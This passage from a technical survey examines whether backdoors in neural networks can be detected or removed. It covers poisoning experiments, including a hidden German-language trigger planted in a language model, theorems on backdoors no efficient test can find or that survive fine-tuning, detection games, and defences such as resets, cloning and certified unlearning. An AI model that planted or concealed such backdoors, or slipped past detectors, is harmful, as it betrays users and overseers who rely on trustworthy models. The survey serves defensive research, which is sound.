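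Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the same poisoned data raised this rate to 60.5%. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered, not just the amount.

The effect was more extreme in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, in prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training on only the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German answers.

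Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the task, so the model can attribute the unusual behaviour to either one. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible. They describe this with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. The share of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger is

S = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) )

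where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The trigger is only a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, S is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

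The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, including the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it fails in some cases. It predicts that poisoned data alone has almost no effect, however much there is, yet 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

None of this shows that repair fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor, because a defender's clean data contain no poisoned examples. It matters more for relearning after the repair, when a user's new data might contain a few triggered examples among many similar clean ones, as in the retuning test by Min's group. The clean examples could then help the model learn the trigger. A definition of removal based on relearning should therefore specify the clean data as well as the number of triggered examples.

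The choice of optimiser also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, the model answered in German for up to 98% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it never did so at any of three learning rates, though those runs may have been too short. The NTK results above describe plain gradient descent, so a proof based on them would not automatically cover a repair that uses AdamW.

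## Undetectable backdoors and what they imply for removal

The explanations of reset defences examined so far all rely on a trace of the backdoor in the weights, such as large changes during unlearning or a sharp minimum. Cryptographic results show that some backdoors leave no trace that a practical computation can find, which limits what anyone can prove about ranking neurons. These results do not rule out removal, because a defence can destroy a backdoor without detecting it.

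### Telling two kinds of model apart

In a detection game, a coin toss decides whether a tester receives a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is the probability of answering "backdoored" for a backdoored model minus the probability of giving that answer for a clean one. A tester with an advantage of 0.02 is right 51% of the time.

Let P_n and Q_n be two probability distributions over models, where n measures the size of the problem. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every algorithm A whose running time is at most some fixed power of n, the advantage

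| Pr_(Z∼P_n)[ A(Z) = 1 ] − Pr_(Z∼Q_n)[ A(Z) = 1 ] |

is negligible. This means that, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and one over every other power of n. A much slower algorithm, such as one that tries every possible key, may still succeed. The definition gives no figure for a network of any particular size, and the theorems that use it depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard.

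*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, defines undetectability relative to a given training algorithm. The attacker's version of the algorithm produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model classifies it differently. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the model cannot distinguish the attacker's models from honestly trained ones, and white-box undetectable if even testers who can read all the weights cannot. Defenders who reset neurons can read the weights, so white-box results matter most for resets.

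### The theorems of 2022

The paper covers three kinds of model:

| Models | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

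A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, it is possible to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the black-box result, a triggered input contains a valid signature. Even a tester who can read the weights cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Defences that search for the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse and i-BAU, would therefore fail. But the theorem does not guarantee that the part of the network that checks signatures is hidden, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

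Random Fourier features are a hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers, so checking the data and the training steps would not expose the backdoor. However, anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The theorem proves that the backdoor is hidden but does not show that it gives the attacker any special power.

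The planted clique problem is to tell an ordinary random graph from one in which someone has secretly connected every pair of nodes in a small group. The result based on this problem has only a sketched proof, and its trigger can change predictions in only one direction. In both white-box results the hidden layer keeps its random weights, so neither covers networks such as ResNet-18, whose hidden layers are trained on data.

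### Backdoors that survive gradient descent

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also shows that fine-tuning can't remove every backdoor. For any network N, there is a network N′ that computes the same function, has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor, and whose weights w satisfy

∇ℓ(w) = 0 for every loss ℓ.

Gradient descent on N′ therefore changes nothing, whatever the data and however long it runs. If N has a backdoor, N′ keeps it.

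Clean unlearning also uses gradient training. On such a network, every neuron would have a neuron weight change (NWC) of zero, so TSBD would have to choose among tied neurons, and its repair fine-tuning would have no effect. The proof works because N′ is redundant enough that changing any one weight leaves its output the same. The proof does not cover a reset that overwrites a tenth of the weights at once.

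Such a network would be easy to spot, because the proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. Small changes to these units' weights almost never change their output, which is why people don't train networks of this kind by gradient descent. A defender could see the units in the architecture or notice that fine-tuning has no effect. The theorem shows that fine-tuning doesn't repair every possible network, but it could still repair every network with ordinary activation functions.

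Signature-based backdoors can persist less conspicuously. The defender cannot produce a valid signature, so the part of the network that checks signatures stays off during fine-tuning. If that part ends in a ReLU, fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, like the silent neuron in the two-neuron example, and no efficient search can find an input that activates it. Pruning silent neurons might still remove it. The paper leaves open whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive gradient descent.

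### Results from 2026

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and vision transformers. Their attack alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The theorem assumes that Sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of deciding whether random samples vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates:

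N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

where v is the unknown direction and θ is the extra variance. For suitable θ and a fixed number of altered layers, distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean reference is at least as hard as solving this problem. The proof shows that the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast, which is weaker than a negligible advantage.

The clean reference is a copy of the original model with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise barely changes the model's predictions, so any sound detector would have to classify the copy as clean. In their tests, the copy agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce weights with such noise. A repository could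 therefore reject every model with this kind of noise while turning away few honest suppliers.

At the tested sizes, clean accuracy alone can sometimes distinguish a backdoored model from its reference copy. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 86.8% as a reference copy and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 84% would flag about nine in ten backdoored models and almost no reference copies. For the vision transformer, the gap was only 0.2 points. The theorem concerns ever wider layers, so these figures don't contradict it, but they show that it doesn't describe every network in the experiments.

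Choudhary and colleagues also tried three published detectors, whose average advantage was 0.12. They tested only ten backdoored models and ten reference copies per setting. With samples this small, a detector that flags three in ten models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of networks. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses n inputs to m values and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Honest and backdoored models then differ in total variation by about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so no tester can distinguish them with a larger advantage, even with unlimited computing time.

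The key to this backdoor is a nonzero vector z such that, for any input x, the network's outputs on x and x + z are unusually close. The key doesn't force a chosen label. Honest networks in this class have such vectors too, but under standard lattice assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one. An honest network and a backdoored one could therefore have exactly the same weights, which is a problem for any definition of removal based on the weights alone.

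Eggen and colleagues build backdoors into trained ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers, using directions that the networks have already learned for telling classes apart. They conjecture that detecting the backdoor is infeasible but do not prove it. In their tests, fine-pruning, clipping the weights, adding noise to them and two trigger-search methods all failed to neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. If the attack depends on directions that the network needs for ordinary recognition, a reset that deletes them must reduce accuracy.

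### The argument against ranking neurons

Suppose an attacker's weights θ_b are white-box indistinguishable from clean weights θ_c. The case against reset defences then runs as follows:

1. Choosing which neurons to reset is an efficient computation on the weights and the clean data. This is true of NWC and of every other practical score that doesn't use the trigger.
2. Every efficient computation gives nearly the same distribution of results on θ_b and θ_c, as far as any efficient test can tell. Otherwise, one could run the computation and use its result to distinguish the models.
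3. A ranking therefore selects the same kinds of neuron, equally often, in clean and backdoored models. Its choices cannot reveal whether there is a backdoor or which neurons carry it.

For example, if a ranking put neuron 17 first in 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, checking whether neuron 17 ranks first would distinguish backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage of 0.8. The argument covers every efficient ranking, including those nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover trigger-activated change (TAC), because computing TAC requires the trigger.

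The argument depends on the backdoor being indistinguishable, and common poisoning attacks don't seem to meet this condition. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Iwahana's group, for example, the attacker's target class stood out more than any class did in a clean network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* itself suggests that data poisoning probably can't produce undetectable backdoors, because existing tests find traces of it. A ranking could therefore work against BadNets, even though no ranking can single out the backdoors in the white-box theorems.

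### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

A defence can reset the right neurons without knowing that they are the right ones. Resetting every weight and training from scratch on trustworthy data removes any backdoor. Similarly, in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the defender can replace the random first layer with a fresh random matrix, and the attacker's vector z then has no special effect in that layer. However, the later layers learned to work with the old matrix, so they need extensive retraining.

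The noise in Choudhary and colleagues' reference copies is a less drastic example. It affects the same neurons as the backdoor, and the theorem does not show that the noise itself is hard to find. If a defender could recognise the noisy neurons, the ranking would select the same neurons in the reference copy and the backdoored model, as the argument requires, but resetting them would still delete the weights that carry the backdoor.

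Fine-tuning can also weaken an undetectable backdoor without identifying anything. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the fully connected layers on 390 to 730 clean images for 20 epochs. The last column below gives the trigger's success rate on the clean network before the attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and network | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Same trigger, clean network |
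|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 99.5% | Over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 99.6% | Over 99% | 18.6% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
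| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack in two of the nine settings and hardly affected it in three, so undetectability does not determine whether a backdoor survives.

Undetectability restricts what a successful repair can look like. If a backdoored model θ_b and a clean model θ_c are indistinguishable, then the repaired models D(θ_b) and D(θ_c) produced by an efficient defence D are indistinguishable too. The defence must therefore reduce the clean model's accuracy by almost exactly as much as the backdoored model's. No efficient test without the key can show whether the repair worked, because the result would look the same either way. For such backdoors, a low attack success rate on the triggers a defender happens to try is no evidence of removal.

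A defender might instead use an efficient check that passes a network only if no trigger in a class T works on it. If T includes the attacker's trigger, the check must reject the backdoored model before the repair. Because no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, the check must also reject almost every clean model from the same training algorithm. A repair that makes the check pass must therefore make even clean networks more provably resistant to triggers. Some methods, such as the averaging in Goldwasser's 2024 paper, provably remove backdoors without determining whether the supplied model has one.

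### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game involving a class F of functions that label each input 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f in F.
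2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in F that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can see the full description of the supplied function and can draw random inputs with the labels the function gives them.

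The attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. The "backdoored" f* would then look like any other function in F, and the defender could only guess whether it had a backdoor. Choosing f first prevents the attacker from counting the removal of f's one exception as a backdoor.

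With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ( VC(F) · ε ) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For functions on a line that switch once from 0 to 1, it is 1, because no such function labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. If VC(F) is a million and ε is one in a hundred million, the defender's chance of failure is about 1%, up to the constant.

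The defender does this by running a learning algorithm on a small random sample to predict the suspect input's label, repeating with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote. The defender flags the input if the vote disagrees with the supplied function. Small samples help because they rarely include an input on which f and f* differ. But the VC dimension of a large neural network typically exceeds its number of weights, so ResNet-18 would require far more inputs than the 2,500 images a post-training defender typically has.

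A defender limited to polynomial time can spot triggers if an algorithm can efficiently learn any function in the class from random examples. Defence can also be possible where efficient learning is not. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than evaluating one tree.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation. The main assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that one can efficiently rewrite programs so that two equally long programs for the same function become indistinguishable.

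This result also applies to repair. Suppose an efficient method could restore any backdoored circuit's original answer at the trigger while leaving almost all of a clean circuit's answers unchanged. A defender could then win the game by flagging any input on which the supplied and repaired circuits gave different answers. So under the same assumptions, no efficient repair method, including one based on resets, can work for every polynomial-size circuit. A method may still work for a narrower class, such as networks that ordinary training produces from poisoned data.

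### Backdoors that enter only through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who rely on poisoned data have less power to hide their trigger rule. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples whose labels depend on V. Let B read off whether the trained model's backdoor fires on an input. Then

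h(x) = B( Train(S), x )

is itself an estimate of V, learned from the m examples in S. If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a fraction ε₀ of the others, h is wrong on at most the larger of these fractions overall. With 10% triggered inputs, ε₁ = 5% and ε₀ = 1%, the error is 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4%.

The proof is short because installing the backdoor through poisoning means learning its rule, V. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of V. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, poisoning can't install the backdoor. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

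This holds only if the training inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs and nothing else in training depends on V. It therefore does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights or optimise the poisoned inputs against the rule. The 2022 theorems involve such attackers, so they are compatible with this result.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on a secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance. In a family of rules of varying complexity, attacker and defender needed nearly the same number of examples if the defender's labels were exact. The defender needed more examples when the labels came from an existing method for reconstructing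 triggers, especially for complex rules.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor and from removing it. Reconstruction could help with removal, because with the rule the defender could train the model to give correct answers on triggered inputs. But reset defences start with no triggered examples. Their 2,500 clean images all have V(x) = 0, so the rule "nothing is a trigger" fits them perfectly. An attacker can also make triggered inputs so rare that the defender never collects a useful sample.

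### Where a theorem remains possible

A theorem based on ranking neurons is most plausible for attackers who can only poison the training data. None of these results rules out such a theorem, and common poisoning attacks leave measurable traces. But Kaneko's result doesn't prove that every poisoning attack leaves a trace detectable with clean images, so the theorem would have to assume or prove that one exists. It would also have to hold the training procedure fixed, because an attacker who controls the random numbers can do more than poison the data.

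When the attacker can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, a theorem can't rely on the ranking to identify the backdoor. It could still show that the reset covers everything the attacker might have altered, or that the repaired network resists every trigger in T, whatever it contained before. Either proof would have to account for how much accuracy a clean network loses under the same reset. If the attacker may supply any polynomial-size circuit as a network, no efficient method can provide such a guarantee under the obfuscation assumption, so the theorem must also restrict the networks or the task.

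## Guarantees that hold whatever the supplied model contains

A defender can guarantee removal by resetting every weight to a random value and training the network on clean data that the attacker had no part in choosing. The result depends only on the architecture, the random numbers and the data, so its probability distribution is the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. This guarantee needs no ranking of neurons and holds even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. It also meets the strictest definition, relearning removal, because none of the old weights remain to speed up relearning.

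The proof requires only that the defender draw the random numbers and check the architecture. It does not guarantee accuracy, and 2,500 photographs are too few to train a good classifier from scratch. A useful defence therefore has to keep something from the supplied model, and a proof has to establish a limit on what the attacker can pass along with it.

### What a partial reset carries over

Let m(θ) be everything that a defence passes on from the supplied weights θ to the repaired model. If θ_b are backdoored weights, θ_c clean ones, and g_b and g_c the repaired models, then

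TV( g_b, g_c ) ≤ TV( m(θ_b), m(θ_c) )

where TV is the total variation distance. The inequality holds because the defence treats both cases identically from that point on, and identical processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. After a full reset m is empty, so both sides are zero.

After a partial reset, m consists of the weights that the defence keeps and the choice of what to reset. TSBD keeps roughly 9.8 million of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, or about 315 million bits at the usual precision. Selecting 15% of 4,810 neurons can convey up to about 2,900 bits, even if the defender then erases every weight of those neurons.

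The attacker can influence which neurons are reset. Suppose neuron A raises the target's score by 5 when the trigger appears and neuron B lowers it by 5. The two effects cancel, so the supplied network ignores the trigger. If the attacker has arranged for B to rank high and A to rank low, the reset removes B but keeps A, which activates the backdoor. A bound on the kept weights therefore has to hold for every selection the attacker can cause.

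A defender can close this second channel by choosing neurons at random or by always resetting the same layer. The kept weights are still a problem, as shown by the quick relearning after FST reset the last layer. SEAM and i-BAU change weights throughout the network, but neither guarantees a limit on what the old weights can pass on.

### Cloning into a fresh network

Another option is to reset everything and let the old network teach the new one. In *MEDIC* (2023), Xu, Tao and colleagues train a randomly initialised network of the same architecture on the clean images, with the loss

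L_ce + λ E_x [ Σ_i w_i(x) ( ( f_i(x) − c_i(x) ) / σ_i )² ]

Here f_i(x) is the value of neuron i in the supplied model, c_i(x) its value in the clone, σ_i the neuron's usual spread, and w_i(x) its importance for image x. λ sets the strength of the imitation. If all neurons are given equal importance, the clone tends to copy the backdoor too. MEDIC therefore gives high importance only to neurons that respond unusually strongly to the image and strongly influence its classification. When a neuron serves both recognition and the backdoor, the clone imitates it mainly on images where it helps recognition.

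Across nine kinds of attack, MEDIC reduced the average attack success rate to 8.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Without the importance weights, the average attack success rate was 36%.

The new network (the clone) receives only the old network's neuron values and gradients on the defender's images. If a backdoor neuron outputs zero on every clean image, nothing the clone receives depends on that neuron's outgoing weight. This guarantees that the clone has exactly the same distribution whether the weight carries a backdoor or is zero.

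Imitation can copy a backdoor neuron that is active on clean images. Xu and colleagues' removal theorem concerns such a case. A network's last layer computes a score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ from two features and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. On clean inputs labelled +1, z₁ is uniform between 0.1 and 1, and z₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.1. On inputs labelled −1, both ranges have the opposite sign. The trigger sets z₂ to a positive constant k, and the attacker wants the network to predict −1 for inputs labelled +1.

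With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.8 and k = 2, the network classifies every clean input correctly. When the trigger is present, the score is z₁ − 1.6, which is always negative, so the attack always succeeds.

The clone starts from w = 0 and minimises

max( 0, 1 − y(w·z) ) + λ (w′·z − w·z)²

averaged over clean inputs, where y is the label and w′ the backdoored weights. The first term is the hinge loss. It pushes w₂ upwards, because on clean inputs z₂ always has the same sign as the label. If λ is small enough, w₂ becomes positive, and the trigger then raises the score instead of lowering it. The backdoor is gone. Fine-tuning starts from w₂ = −0.8 and may stop before w₂ reaches zero, so Xu and colleagues conclude that cloning guarantees removal here and fine-tuning doesn't.

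The fresh start has the advantage that training has nothing to undo, but the contrast depends on stopping early. Fine-tuning with the hinge loss alone also increases w₂, which is positive by the time w₁ has grown from 1 to about 5.

The limit on λ matters more. The paper's formula for it appears to have a sign error, but this example is simple enough to solve directly. The combined loss is convex, so training ends at the same point wherever it starts. For λ below about 5, the final w₂ is positive. For λ = 10, it is about −0.41, and the trigger still works on roughly three-quarters of the inputs labelled +1. With imitation alone, the clone's weights end up equal to w′, so the clone has the backdoor even though no training input contained the trigger. MEDIC's experiments show the same trade-off, with both clean accuracy and the attack success rate increasing as λ was raised.

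The example also keeps the attacker's features z and trains only the last layer from scratch. In a full network, the clone must learn its features by imitation too. MEDIC treats every position in a filter's output as a separate neuron, so a layer of 64 filters at full CIFAR-10 resolution gives the clone 65,536 values to imitate per image. No one has shown that so many values cannot convey a backdoor. The German-speaking language model in experiments by Clarke's group picked up its hidden habit from lists of numbers that another model had written, which suggests that they might. However, that student began as a copy of the same model, while MEDIC's clone begins from random weights.

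### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

Certified unlearning limits what passes from the old network to the new one by adding noise. It comes from privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete their data, including whatever a trained model has retained of them. Suppose an algorithm A trains a model on data D, and an unlearning method U is supposed to remove the influence of a subset D_f. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning method if there is a reference procedure R that never sees D_f and, for every set O of possible models,

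Pr( U(A(D)) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε Pr( R(D∖D_f) ∈ O ) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. D∖D_f is the data that remain.

For backdoors, O could be the set of models that some trigger in a class T fools more than 10% of the time, or the set of models that relearn a backdoor from five images. If the reference procedure produces such a model with probability 1%, and ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then unlearning produces one with probability at most 1.65%. One natural reference procedure is to retrain without D_f. Koloskova and colleagues mostly retrain without D_f and then apply the same unlearning steps, which gives the never-poisoned twin after the same defence.

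The crudest method treats the weights as one long vector, shortens it to length C₀ if it is longer, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. The noise has standard deviation

σ = C₀ √( 8 ln(1.25/δ) ) / ε

Two vectors of length at most C₀ are at most 2C₀ apart, and noise of this size hides a difference of 2C₀ in any direction. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it holds even if the supplier is malicious.

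For C₀ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of 19.4 per weight. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 19.4 × √11,000,000, or 64,000, while the weight vector it is added to has a length of at most 1. The guarantee holds, but almost nothing of the supplied model remains, so adding the noise is little better than resetting every weight.

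### Spreading the noise over many steps

Noisy fine-tuning, the method of Koloskova and colleagues, adds noise a little at a time while training on the remaining data:

θ₀ = clip_C₀(θ)

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − γ( clip_C₁(g_t) + κθ_t ) + ξ_t

where clip_C shortens a vector to length C if it is longer, g_t is the gradient at step t, γ the learning rate, κ the strength of weight decay and ξ_t fresh Gaussian noise. Imagine running this from two different starting models with the same data. Clipping stops the gradients from driving the two runs apart by more than 2γC₁ per step, and each dose of noise hides part of the gap between them. Without weight decay, T steps give (ε, δ)-unlearning if the noise in each step has variance

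σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) ( C₀ + C₁γT )² / ( ε²T )

The required noise is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With the earlier values and γC₁ = 0.001, this means 1,000 steps and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.29, one-fifteenth of that needed for adding the noise all at once.

However, over 1,000 steps the doses add up to a standard deviation of about 41 per weight, more than twice that of the single dose. Spreading the noise helps only because training can repair some of the damage along the way. In this example training can't repair much, because the clipped gradients move the weights by at most 1 in total, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 135,000.

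Weight decay keeps the noise from building up, but it also erases the supplied model. In one run that Koloskova and colleagues describe in detail, γ is 0.01 and κ is 50, so every step halves the weights. After 30 steps, less than a billionth of the original weights is left. Accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook retraining within about an epoch of ordinary training. They suggest that useful information had survived, but with so little of the original weights left, it seems at least as likely that the model had a better starting point for training.

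Their fully noised networks were small, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning reached 50% accuracy in 23 or 24 epochs, while retraining took 30. They expect larger networks to be harder, because the noise grows with the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) confirms this for a small vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

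### Why a guarantee for every starting model costs so much

Dolgova and Stich also explain why better engineering may not fix the problem. If a guarantee covers every possible starting model, it covers one with random weights. Let "failure" mean that the final accuracy is below some target. Then

Pr( failure from random weights ) ≤ e^ε Pr( failure from the trained model ) + 2δ

With ε = 0.5, if noisy fine-tuning of the trained model fails 10% of the time, running the same steps from random weights fails at most about 16.5% of the time. Training from scratch for the same number of steps therefore works nearly as well, so the method either takes about as long as retraining or can't reliably reach a good accuracy. The argument applies to any method that fixes its number of steps in advance.

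A backdoor defender lacks data more than time, but the same inequality applies. The defender's own 2,500 images must be nearly enough to produce whatever accuracy the repaired model reaches.

Dolgova and Stich avoid this by no longer covering the worst case. In ordinary unlearning, the supplied model and the retrained one come from the same honest training procedure, so they should be close. Dolgova and Stich estimate the distance from ten pairs of training runs that share their starting weights, random seeds and data order, and add only enough noise to hide a difference of that size. They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, keeping the others fixed. When they made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class, it reached 83.37% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.14% in 46 minutes for retraining.

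### When the trainer is hostile

This shortcut doesn't work against an attacker, who can supply a backdoored model with any weights. Comparing pairs of honest runs therefore doesn't show how far those weights are from a clean model's. Some earlier certificates have a similar weakness because they require the trainer to have added noise during the original training. *Hard to Forget*, a 2021 paper on poisoning attacks against certified unlearning, notes that work in this area assumes well-behaved users, and shows that someone who contributes carefully chosen data can make later deletions much slower.

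Certificates for part of a network also assume that the rest is trustworthy. Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 that others had trained on public images, replaced its last layer with three new ones, and applied noisy fine-tuning only to those. The resulting network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine epochs, about 10% sooner than retraining. The certificate covers the whole network because the frozen layers were never trained on the data to be forgotten. In a backdoored model, the layers that a defender would like to freeze may be the ones that detect the trigger. Dolgova and Stich note that permanently freezing some weights "would require an additional cleanliness argument", and a proof for partial resets needs such an argument.

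For the certificate to guarantee that the backdoor is gone, a developer who holds the training data must also find all the poisoned images. The certificate compares the unlearned model with one trained on D∖D_f. If poisoned images remain in D∖D_f, the reference model has the backdoor, and the more closely the unlearned model matches it, the more likely the backdoor is to survive.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, identifying 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to remove the manipulation's effect, even by retraining from scratch without them. On CIFAR-10, this would leave about 100 poisoned images out of 50,000. One approximate method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a BadNets backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but significantly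 reduced accuracy. It failed completely when the attacker had instead swapped labels between two classes. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) later reduced this approach's average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Dampening can outperform retraining because it uses the known poisoned images to find the weights responsible, while retraining only leaves those images out.

Even when every poisoned example has been identified, unlearning those examples may not remove the backdoor. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical unlearning methods that had done well in other evaluations and found that they failed to remove the effects of many kinds of poisoning. They judge that such methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox*, a 2025 comparison of unlearning methods, reports more mixed results,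 with success depending heavily on the type and setting of the attack. These methods have no certificate, so their failures don't contradict any theorem, but the failures show that a method can pass the usual tests of forgetting and still leave a backdoor.

A post-training defender has none of the original training data, so the only certificate available is the worst-case one, with the defender's own clean images as the training set. This certificate guarantees removal of the backdoor against any supplier, but the defender loses nearly as much as with a full reset.

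### Replacing the supplied model with a canonical one

The inequality that makes worst-case certificates so demanding depends on covering useless starting models. A defender has no reason to cover those, since a few labelled examples are enough to reject an inaccurate model. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose removal guarantee for linear tasks appeared earlier, build their approach on the restriction to accurate models. In their very broad description of a backdoor, many functions are accurate on a given task, an attacker maliciously picks one of them, and the defence should undo that choice.

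Canonicalisation does this. For each data distribution D, fix a distribution G_D of clean models that doesn't depend on the supplied model f. A defence R canonicalises if, for every f with an error of at most ε₀ on D,

TV( R(f), G_D ) ≤ μ and Pr( error of R(f) > ε₁ ) ≤ μ

where μ is negligible. Any two accurate models, honest or malicious, then lead to repaired models whose distributions differ by at most 2μ. This rules out every later use of the backdoor, including relearning. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

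To be worth using, the defence must also be cheaper than training a new model. Their methods achieve this through self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting reliable answers from a faulty program. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (n = 100 keeps only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, draw a random number u and compute

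P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

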